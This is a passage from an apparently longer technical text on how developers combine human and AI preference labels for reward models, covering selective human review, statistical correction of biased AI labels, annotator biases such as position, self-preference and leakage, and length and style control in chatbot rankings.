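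Lambert writes that many new projects now skip human data in favor of AI labels or an existing reward model. For example, Tulu 3 used GPT-4o, and Rufus-Air used an open reward model. NVIDIA instead relied on human specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference. The case for specialists is strongest on questions where an AI annotator may make errors that only someone with training would notice. The large laboratories don't publish their mix of human and AI labels, so most of the evidence about how to combine them comes from open projects.

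*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people labeled a small "gold" set. The protocol required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final decision themselves.

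The gold labels then guided the AI annotators. The team trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs, tested it on the gold set, and looked for unlabeled pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. For each gold pair, it retrieved up to eight similar ones. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct response, the number was

8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

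Each gold pair that the reward model got wrong added eight new pairs to the data, and each pair it got right with 90% confidence added one. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs. The second stage had no human labeling. It used two reward models, one from the first stage and one trained only on human-verified labels, to choose which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep or relabel.

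The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, based on Qwen3, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The team reports that experiments removing parts of the process confirmed the value of both the human labels and the protocol, though the benchmark scores alone can't show how much the human labels contributed. Most of the human effort went into steering and checking the AI annotators, which made nearly all the labels.

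### Sending selected pairs to people

Skywork's team used human labels to find the kinds of pairs its reward model handled badly. Another approach is to look for individual AI labels that are probably wrong and have people redo those. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this without needing any human labels to begin with:

1. An AI annotator labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels.
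2. The reward model scores the same pairs. The developer sorts them by how far the response the AI chose leads the one it rejected.
3. Pairs with a large lead keep their AI labels, because the reward model and the AI annotator agree.
4. Where the reward model strongly favors the response that the AI rejected, the developer reverses the label automatically. People label pairs with less extreme disagreement, starting next to the ones that were reversed.
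5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and repeats the process.

On HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, this approach matched the accuracy of full human labeling with 6–7% of the human effort. Policies trained on the resulting labels outperformed policies trained on all the human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to how they selected the data, which is plausible if the selection removed some careless human choices.

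The method works well for isolated mistakes but poorly for consistent ones. Suppose the AI annotator nearly always prefers the longer response. The reward model learns to score length, so its scores match the AI's labels on those pairs and nobody reviews them. If the AI occasionally picks a short, correct response, that label looks like the mistake, and the automatic step may reverse it. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the dataset. This check can reveal an AI that has misunderstood the task, but probably not one whose preferences are off by a few percentage points.

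*ACT as Human* (2025), which studied data labeling in general, suggests deciding how many items people should review by measuring the AI's error rate and adding a margin. The AI critiques its own labels, and people check the most doubtful ones. Reviewing only as many items as the AI gets wrong was not quite enough, because the AI overlooks some of its errors. Reviewing an extra 10% nearly eliminated the resulting loss of accuracy in four of six datasets. If an AI annotator matches people on 80% of preference pairs, people would need to review more than 20% of the pairs under this rule. That may be too many, since some of the disagreement is a difference in taste that review can't settle.

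One more human label may not be enough for a contested pair. *JABER* (2026) describes QUORUM, a method that divides a fixed budget between people and AI and can buy several judgments of the same item. A developer could use such a method to get many human opinions on a contested pair and a single AI label on an easy one.

### Random and systematic errors

A common argument for keeping some human labels is that people's mistakes are mostly random and cancel out, while an AI annotator repeats the same mistakes. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI labels as "systematically—not randomly—wrong" and concludes that collecting more of them does not average out the error.

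An experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this. For each pair, they had the AI annotator write several explanations, then averaged the resulting preferences. Averaging lowered its agreement with people. If its mistakes had come from chance variation in its reasoning, averaging should have removed some of them.

The claim about people is weaker. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, annotators judging summaries agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. If they had departed from the researchers' standard only through independent mistakes, they should have agreed with the researchers more often, because either of two annotators could make a mistake. Unless the researchers were more careless than the annotators, the annotators must have shared a tendency that the researchers lacked. Lambert describes another shared error, preferring responses that flatter the user or repeat the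 user's beliefs. Instructions to annotators often don't mention it, so hiring more people under the same instructions would not remove it.

People and AI can also make the same errors, especially if the human annotators consult language models, as Skywork's did. A second opinion may then repeat the first mistake. *JABER* allows for a persistent bias that annotators share, and chooses the next check on a label based on how much it should reduce the expected loss.

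People and AI annotators therefore differ only in degree. Hiring more people, particularly from different places, usually brings in different habits that partly cancel out. Collecting more labels from one AI annotator repeats the same habits, as it would with one person.

For example, suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a bulleted list to a paragraph with the same content. The true figure is 50%, but the AI annotator chooses the list 55% of the time, a bias of five percentage points. With n independent labels, the standard error of a share near 50% is about √(0.25/n), which is five percentage points for 100 labels. The last column shows the typical error, √(bias² + standard error²).

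| Labels | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 AI | 5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 AI | 5 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 AI | 5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 human, no shared error | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 human, no shared error | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 human, shared error of 3 points | 3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

One hundred human labels are about as accurate here as 10,000 AI labels, and further AI labels would barely help. This depends on the size of the AI's bias. If that bias were two points, the developer would need 625 human labels to be as accurate as a very large number of AI labels. If people share an error, adding human labels also eventually stops helping.

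Policy training can magnify the AI's five-point bias, just as it can magnify a small difference between annotator groups. If the starting model wrote a list half the time, the best policy with β at 0.1 would write one 88% of the time.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Simply pooling the two kinds of labels does little for the bias. If 100 human labels average 50% and 900 AI labels average 55%, the pool averages 54.5%. A better method is to have people label a random sample of the pairs that the AI has labeled, and use the overlap to correct the AI. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. For the share of pairs in which people prefer the list, the estimate is

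human share in the sample + w × (AI share in all pairs − AI share in the sample)

where w sets how much the AI labels count. Suppose the AI chooses the list in 55% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 100, the AI chooses it in 58% and people in 52%. The AI's higher figure in the sample suggests that, by chance, the sample contains more than its share of pairs with good lists, so the human figure is probably a little high as well. With w at 0.6, the estimate is 52 + 0.6 × (55 − 58), or 50.2%.

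The AI's bias affects both AI shares equally, so it cancels for any w. The developer can therefore choose the w that gives the least random error. That w is the covariance between the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels. With a very large number of AI labels, this w reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between human and AI labels. If lists and paragraphs win equally often and the AI errs equally often in each direction, the correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which human and AI labels agree.

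| Agreement between AI and people | Best w | Reduction in variance | Standard error with 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 9% | 4.8 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% | 4.0 points |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% | 2.2 points |

An AI bias of five points barely changes these figures. At 80% agreement, 100 human labels plus the AI's are worth about 156 human labels, and at 95% they are worth about 526. The simplest version of the method sets w to 1, which makes the estimate worse than ignoring the AI whenever agreement is below 75%. Lee and colleagues' AI annotator was below that level for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers may be able to get more from the same AI by using its probabilities instead of its choices, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends for statistical studies that combine AI and human labels.

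The correction can only move the estimate toward the preferences of the people in the sample, so the corrected estimate will contain any error they share. Frankel and colleagues show that, unless human and AI labels are perfectly correlated, adding AI labels cannot reduce the random error below a level set by the size of the human sample.

The same idea works for training a policy. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to the DPO loss:

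corrected loss = loss on AI labels − (loss on AI labels in the sample − loss on human labels in the sample)

If a different model generated the sample's responses, each sampled pair also needs a weight to make the sample resemble the rest of the data.

To test this, Xia and colleagues made a small AI annotator favor longer summaries, so that it matched the target labels only 63% of the time. When 20% of the pairs had target labels, ordinary DPO on the mixture produced summaries that beat the reference summaries in 71.8% of comparisons. The correction raised this to 74.6%, a little over a quarter of the way to the 81.6% achieved with target labels throughout. The target labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged the summaries. The improvement was similar, from 71.9% to 74.1%, when the judge was GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training. The experiment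 shows that a small sample can move a policy toward a chosen annotator's preferences, but it did not test how well this works with people.

Frankel and colleagues argue that removing all the bias is often a mistake. In the example with 80% agreement, the corrected estimate is unbiased but has a standard error of four points. Moving it about 40% of the way back toward the AI's 55% would add two points of bias but reduce the typical error to 3.1 points. However, the developer has to know the size of the bias to choose how far to move the estimate. With 100 human labels, the estimate of the bias has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a bias of five points is hard to distinguish from none.

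Their method estimates the compromise during training. In one experiment, 5% of the pairs kept their original labels, and a weaker reward model labeled the rest, with 74% agreement. Training on the original labels alone gave a reward model with 66% accuracy. Pooling the labels gave 68%, an unbiased correction 71%, and the new method 78%. But the method also gained five points over the original labels alone when the AI labels came from an untrained model and were no better than guesses, so part of the gain must have a cause other than information in the AI labels. Most of the other experiments reversed labels at random, which does not test systematic errors.

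### Criteria for the choice

Whether an AI could replace annotators, even in principle, depends on their role. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, an AI that follows the written policy can do most of the labeling, and the designers can label a random sample to check it. If the labels are supposed to have authority in Coyne's sense, which comes from who the annotators are, AI labels can't replace human ones, however well the AI predicts what people would choose.

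For factual questions, the choice depends on who can check the answer. An AI annotator that can use a search engine and run code may be enough for everyday facts and short programs. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, because biased labels could do serious harm there. When data is confidential, a company may allow only its own specialists to see it, so they have to do the labeling.

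On matters of taste, a single AI label hides disagreement between people. A developer who wants to know how groups differ needs human labels from each group, because the AI may predict one group better than another. With 100 labels from each of four groups, an agreement rate of 80% within a group has a standard error of about four percentage points. Developers need far fewer human labels for questions on which people mostly agree, such as whether a summary is readable.

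Developers should test an AI annotator on each new task before relying on it. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a statistical test by Calderon and colleagues that uses a limited number of human labels to decide whether an AI can credibly replace human annotators. It also cites a 2023 comparison by Mohta and colleagues in which models trained on AI labels consistently did worse than models trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues found no such gap the same year, so an AI annotator's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

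Finally, cheap AI labels are worth buying only if they agree with human labels often enough. Suppose a human label costs as much as ten AI labels, and the developer can afford 200 human labels. If the developer buys only human labels, the estimated share who prefer lists has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If AI labels agree with human labels 80% of the time, the best mixture is about 160 human labels and 380 AI labels, which also gives a standard error of 3.5 points. At 95% agreement, about 120 human labels and 790 AI labels reduce it to 2.5 points.

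AI labels are more useful for training a reward model than for estimating a single percentage, even when they agree only moderately with human labels, because training needs labels on many kinds of prompts and a few hundred human labels can't cover them all. Whatever the mix of human and AI labels, the developer should spend part of the human budget on randomly chosen pairs. If people label only the pairs where the AI seems unsure, the developer won't find the mistakes it makes with confidence.

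## Finding the errors that AI annotators make

Developers can catch some of an AI annotator's confident mistakes without human labels by showing it the same two responses in both orders. If it picks a different response each time, at least one of its choices is wrong. Other errors, such as favoring responses from related models, are harder to detect without human labels to compare against. Those labels are less useful if the people who made them secretly asked a chatbot which response to choose.

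### Order effects

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models write fixed-length summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then asked four AI annotators to compare the summaries in both orders. When an annotator had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed its choice on 24% to 53% of pairs.

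The favored position was usually the one next to the article. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in 52% of pairs and whichever came second in 1%. With the article after them, those figures were 7% and 26%. Developers therefore need to test the exact prompt they plan to use.

The size of the effect also varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), position barely affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second response. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI annotators ranked five responses at a time, and the response in each position was ranked first 18% to 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, made inconsistent choices on 76% of pairs.

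The order of the responses probably decides the outcome when the AI annotator can't distinguish them by quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order has the largest effect when the responses are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues could not use the similarity of two summaries to predict whether swapping them would change the AI's choice, but nearly all their pairs were very similar.

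One of their results shows how much a fixed order can bias a comparison. With the article last, GPT-5-mini chose whichever summary came second in 40% of pairs, whichever came first in 8%, and the same summary both times in 51%. Suppose a developer compares two equally good models and always shows the new model's response second. The new model wins the 40% and about half of the 51%, or 66% in total. Randomizing the order brings this back to 50% on average. Because the reward model isn't given the position, the error then becomes noise instead of a bias. But nearly half the labels still carry no information about the responses. The developer can identify those pairs by asking in both orders, and treat them as ties.

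Allowing the AI to declare ties alone increased inconsistency in six of eight settings, partly because the AI called some pairs equal in one order but not in the other. When the AI judged one criterion at a time, having it first write an analysis of the summaries and allowing ties reduced inconsistency by 44–65%. But it then called 51–67% of comparisons equal in both orders and named a consistent winner in only 9–29%. The experiment had no human labels, so it doesn't show that the remaining choices were more accurate.

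### Preference for its own responses

An AI annotator can favor its own responses only if the candidates come from different models. Even then, how often it picks its own responses is hard to interpret because they may be better, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. Looking only at pairs where its own response is worse helps only partly, because a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at recognizing the right answer, whoever wrote it.

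Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the AI's inferior response with another model's inferior response to the same question:

excess self-preference = P(AI picks its own inferior response) − P(AI picks another model's inferior response)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answer over a right one 35.5% of the time, but the excess was only 0.3 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B did so 65.4% of the time, and the excess was 23.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

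That average combines very different models. GPT-4, for example, was less likely to pick its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior summaries. A developer therefore has to test its own AI annotator. On open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues relied on other language models to decide which response was worse. Human labels are a better standard. The developer can take pairs in which people ranked the annotator's own response lower, and check whether the annotator misjudges these pairs more often than similar pairs that contain none of its responses.

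The simplest precaution is to hide who wrote each response. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference in blind evaluation after accounting for quality and how harshly each model scored. But models usually scored a response higher when told it was their own and lower when told another model wrote it, whether or not that was true.

### Preference leakage

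Hiding names does not help if the AI annotator favors a style that another model learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of responses. The three original models compared these "students'" answers to 1,305 questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

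The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If a student's win rate is W according to its teacher and V according to the other student's teacher, its relative advantage is

(W − V) / (W + V)

and the score is the average for the two students. If the teacher gives its student a win rate of 62% and the other teacher gives it 38%, the score is 24%. That is about what the team found for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They used this pair to test other relationships:

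| Relationship between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant version | 2.8% |

These scores come from students that imitated full responses. In the experiment closest to AI preference labeling, students first trained on human-written text, then on labels from GPT-4o or Gemini using DPO. The score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47%. Labels alone seem to pass on much less of an AI's style than its responses do.

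Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming. Li and colleagues classify programming as subjective because a task can have many acceptable solutions. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' responses, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their distinctive style reduced the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges therefore seem to respond to familiar features without recognizing where they came from.

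The score cannot show which judge is biased. All the high scores in the main experiment involved Gemini, while those for GPT-4o and Llama ranged from −0.1% to 1.7%. Gemini alone may have favored its students, or GPT-4o and Llama may simply have similar tastes. Human labels can distinguish these possibilities. Li and colleagues used them in a separate test of GPT-4, where they calculated

error bias = error rate when people preferred the unrelated response − error rate when people preferred the related one

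Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the error bias from 17.8 to 7.3. It is simpler to have an unrelated AI judge the results, as Xia and colleagues did with their Claude-labeled policies.

### Whose judgments AI labels resemble

An AI annotator with none of these problems may still agree with some people more than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings in each group of raters, rather than comparing average ratings. Similarity ranged from 0, for distributions at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, for identical distributions.

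The models were closest to White and college-educated annotators, and almost equally close to men and women. For models trained to follow instructions, similarity was on average 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, which is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one step on the five-point scale.

An earlier comparison, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), found no large, consistent tilt toward particular groups. Different models tended to agree with the same groups within a dataset, but those groups changed from one dataset to another. Occhipinti and colleagues took all three tasks from a single English-language collection, so their pattern may not hold elsewhere, and developers should check for it on their own prompts.

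Using human labels doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the reward model starts out as a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama scored words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models had the same biases.

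The researchers then trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between them shrank early in training but never disappeared. With about 100,000, it mostly closed, though reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed. One-word answers are a narrow test, but a developer can check for similar effects by training two reward models from unrelated base models on the same labels and reading the responses they rank differently.

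AI annotators can also be checked against popularity with real users. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. When four AI annotators ranked a sample of these answers, each one's average rank correlation with the votes fell between −0.13 and 0.18, where guessing would give 0. When asked to write more popular answers, language models added more explicit reasoning, while popular human answers stood out more for emotion and memorable expression.

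This doesn't show that AI annotators would be bad at predicting human preference labels. Votes also depend on when someone posted an answer and how many people saw it. People may also choose differently when comparing answers side by side than when upvoting. When 100 people compared AI-written answers with human-written ones, they preferred the AI's 60% of the time, though they thought it looked more human only 7% of the time.

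### Asking an AI to answer as a member of a group

Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-trained models to answer as a member of a group, in order to increase their agreement with that group, often reduced it instead. On offensiveness, a prompt to answer as a Black annotator reduced similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, and a prompt to answer as a Black woman reduced it by 0.087. Similarity to women and to Asian annotators each fell by 0.035.

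The prompts exaggerated some real differences between groups and created others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but prompting the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but prompting the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The prompts did help models without instruction training, but those models were less accurate to begin with.

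Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for simulated annotators in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked language models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, then compared the estimates with the judgments of at least 50 members of the group. For women, a single AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. It was also more accurate than a single person's estimate of what the group would think, even when that person belonged to the group.

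But an average of three to five labels is imprecise. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no labels has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 4), or about 23 percentage points. An AI estimate that is typically wrong by 23 points would be just as accurate. Such an estimate could be useful to a developer who can afford only a few labels per comment, but it wouldn't reveal a five-point difference between groups.

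The two studies are also compatible because they measured different things. If most groups agree about most comments, an AI can estimate each group's average fairly well without knowing how the groups differ. Amin and colleagues found that errors were larger for narrower and less common groups, and that people were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Asking a model to reason first sometimes made its estimates worse, because the model then applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

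Simulating a group with AI therefore can't replace recruiting its members. AI estimates are most likely to be wrong about the differences that justify recruiting the group, and the developer needs labels from real members to check the estimates.

### Human annotators who secretly use chatbots

Comparing AI labels with human labels works only if people made the human labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated ones, and some of the other 56 may have received them without noticing.

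These figures are about writing and don't measure how many preference labels come from chatbots. Choosing a response takes one click, so annotators have less to gain by cheating, but reading two long responses still takes effort. Cheating is also harder to detect. The most common signs in the survey were an AI-like writing style, which a preference label doesn't have, and unusually fast work. Disabling copy and paste makes cheating less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

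Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test for labels alone. The developer has an AI label the same items, groups the items by the AI's choice, and calculates for each annotator

score = agreement with others on the same item − agreement with others across different items

Suppose the AI chose A on every pair in a set, and careful annotators choose A on 70% of them. Two careful annotators would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree on 76% of the pairs they both labeled, the score is 0.18 (0.76 − 0.58). Someone who copies the AI always answers A. That matches a careful annotator's answer 70% of the time, whether the two answers are for the same pair or different pairs, so the score is zero.

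The test needs several annotators per pair, and it works best if the developer runs it with the same AI that the cheaters used. It can catch people who copy only some of their answers from an AI, but not those who combine the AI's answer with their own judgment in more complicated ways. An honest annotator with unusual tastes can get a low score, so developers should investigate low scorers rather than dismiss them on the score alone.

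A vendor that checks only for agreement and keeps the annotators who agree most might select people who copy an AI. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI labels agreed with human labels about as often as people agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed less, even with copy and paste disabled.

Copied labels also hide the AI's errors from the buyer. Suppose an AI annotator agrees with people on 70% of pairs, but 30% of the "human" labels are copies of its answers. Measured agreement is then 0.7 × 70% + 30%, or 79%. In the earlier example of bulleted lists, where the rates were 50% for people and 55% for the AI, the same share of copies would raise the apparent human rate to 51.5%. The AI's bias would then appear to be 3.5 points instead of 5, and correcting the AI with this sample would leave 30% of its bias in place.

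### An audit plan

A developer can check for all these errors with one set of preference pairs:

1. Draw a random sample from every important type of task, and record which model wrote each response. Have several people from each relevant group label the same pairs. Some should work under supervision, so the developer can check whether unsupervised annotators agree with the AI suspiciously often.
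2. Run the AI annotator on every pair in both orders, with model names removed. Report how often it picks the first position both times and how often it picks the second, since an overall rate of inconsistency hides the direction.
3. Add at least two AI annotators from other families, preferably with no known training on one another's responses. Pairs on which they disagree deserve human review, but their agreement doesn't prove a label right, because they may share a bias such as a preference for long responses.
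4. Where the responses come from different models, calculate the error bias for each AI annotator and its relatives. This needs a fairly large sample. If the two error rates are 30% and 22%, the difference has a standard error of 4.4 points with 200 pairs of each kind and 2.8 points with 500.
5. Split the results by task and group, and compare the AI's agreement with each group to the agreement among the group's own members.

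Suppose the last step gives these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Task and group | Agreement among people in the group | Agreement between the AI and the group |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, group 1 | 85% | 84% |
| Factual questions, group 2 | 85% | 83% |
| Personal advice, group 1 | 72% | 71% |
| Personal advice, group 2 | 71% | 61% |

On average, the AI agrees with people 75% of the time, close to the 78% rate at which people agree with one another. Most of the gap comes from group 2's labels on personal advice. The developer could keep the AI annotator for factual questions and spend the budget for human annotators on advice, with enough people from group 2 to learn what that group prefers.

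## Measuring length and style preferences in the labels

Human and AI annotators may all prefer long responses, so comparing their labels can miss length bias. Developers also need to measure how often the longer response in a pair wins. This rate is hard to interpret because a longer response often contains more of what the user wanted.

### Raw and adjusted rates

Suppose a developer has labels for 1,000 pairs, and an expert has checked which response in each pair is more accurate.

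| The longer response is | Pairs | Wins for the longer response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Less accurate | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

The 62% looks like a clear preference for length. But the annotators also preferred accuracy, and the longer response was usually the more accurate one. A logistic regression can separate the two:

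log-odds that the longer response wins = b + c × a

Here a is +1 if the longer response is more accurate and −1 if less accurate. The log-odds are 1.39 for a win rate of 80% and −0.62 for 35%. The length term b is their midpoint, 0.38, and c is half the difference between them, 1.00. At equal accuracy (a = 0), the longer response would win 59.5% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 63%, so the preference isn't due to chance alone.

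None of the 1,000 pairs was equal in accuracy, though, so the 59.5% is a prediction that depends on the shape of the logistic curve. The developer should check it on some equally accurate pairs.

Unmeasured differences in quality are a bigger problem. Suppose the longer response is also more complete in 70% of pairs, regardless of which is more accurate, and that at equal accuracy the more complete response wins 75% of the time. Annotators with no preference for length would then produce almost exactly the win rates in the table. If longer responses instead tend to be worse organized and annotators dislike that, the length term will be too low. Collecting more labels would narrow the confidence interval without fixing either error.

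The length term also depends on who judged accuracy. If the expert makes random mistakes, the regression removes too little of the effect of accuracy, and the length term stays too high. If the annotators judged accuracy themselves, they may have rated long responses as more accurate because they liked long responses, and the regression would then understate the length bias.

### Style control in public rankings

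LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to Chatbot Arena, the public site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. The site ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, which gives each chatbot a strength. *Style control* adds terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

The four z's are differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. For length, the difference is

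(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then standardized. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative: 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02.

The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a response with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer responses tend to contain more lists. Interpreting the coefficient for one style feature therefore requires knowing which others were in the regression.

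The effect on the rankings was sometimes large:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Model strength has the same role here as accuracy had in the worked example, but it captures only a model's average quality. When a model explains its reasoning on a hard question, its response may be both longer and better than usual, in which case the regression attributes the improvement to length. LMSYS gives this example and calls its analysis observational.

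Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes by users of the company's chat application. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The rest were presumably ties. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest responses, from first to fourth. Controlling for formatting moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

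Scale AI also included loading time in its analysis and found that users preferred slower responses. It suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Models may also take longer when they write better responses, a difference that a single strength score per model can't capture. Few people enjoy waiting, so this result is a reason to interpret the length coefficient cautiously too.

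Other features of style predict votes. In 2025, Arena added emoji and tone to its controls, using a language model to classify tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Those users wanted a negative tone, so treating it as a bias would be a mistake.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. For these votes, it added one regression term to correct for a preference for the response on the left, and another to correct for an advantage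 to models from the same company as the earlier responses. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena added a ranking by factual accuracy and another that uses reward models based on millions of users' preferences. The second ranking could reproduce those users' taste in style.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Developers could easily raise a model's win rate by making it write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected this with a regression that has three terms:

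log-odds that the model beats the baseline = model term + f × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

Because tanh flattens out, each additional word counts for less as the length difference grows. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and calculated the resulting win rate.

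To test the correction, they told several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview, original win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 preview, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

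An older GPT-4, whose responses were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, which may mean that their developers had optimized for AlpacaEval's bias toward longer responses.

The length correction creates a different way to game the win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated that the model would win 25.9% of the time at equal length. This is the problem of unmeasured quality again, since the truncated responses lost because they were useless. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the estimate to 12.2%.

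A length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if the responses were equally long, which can be very different from what people choose when they aren't. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the two for GPT-4 under three prompts. It also had people compare GPT-4's responses with reference responses of similar length:

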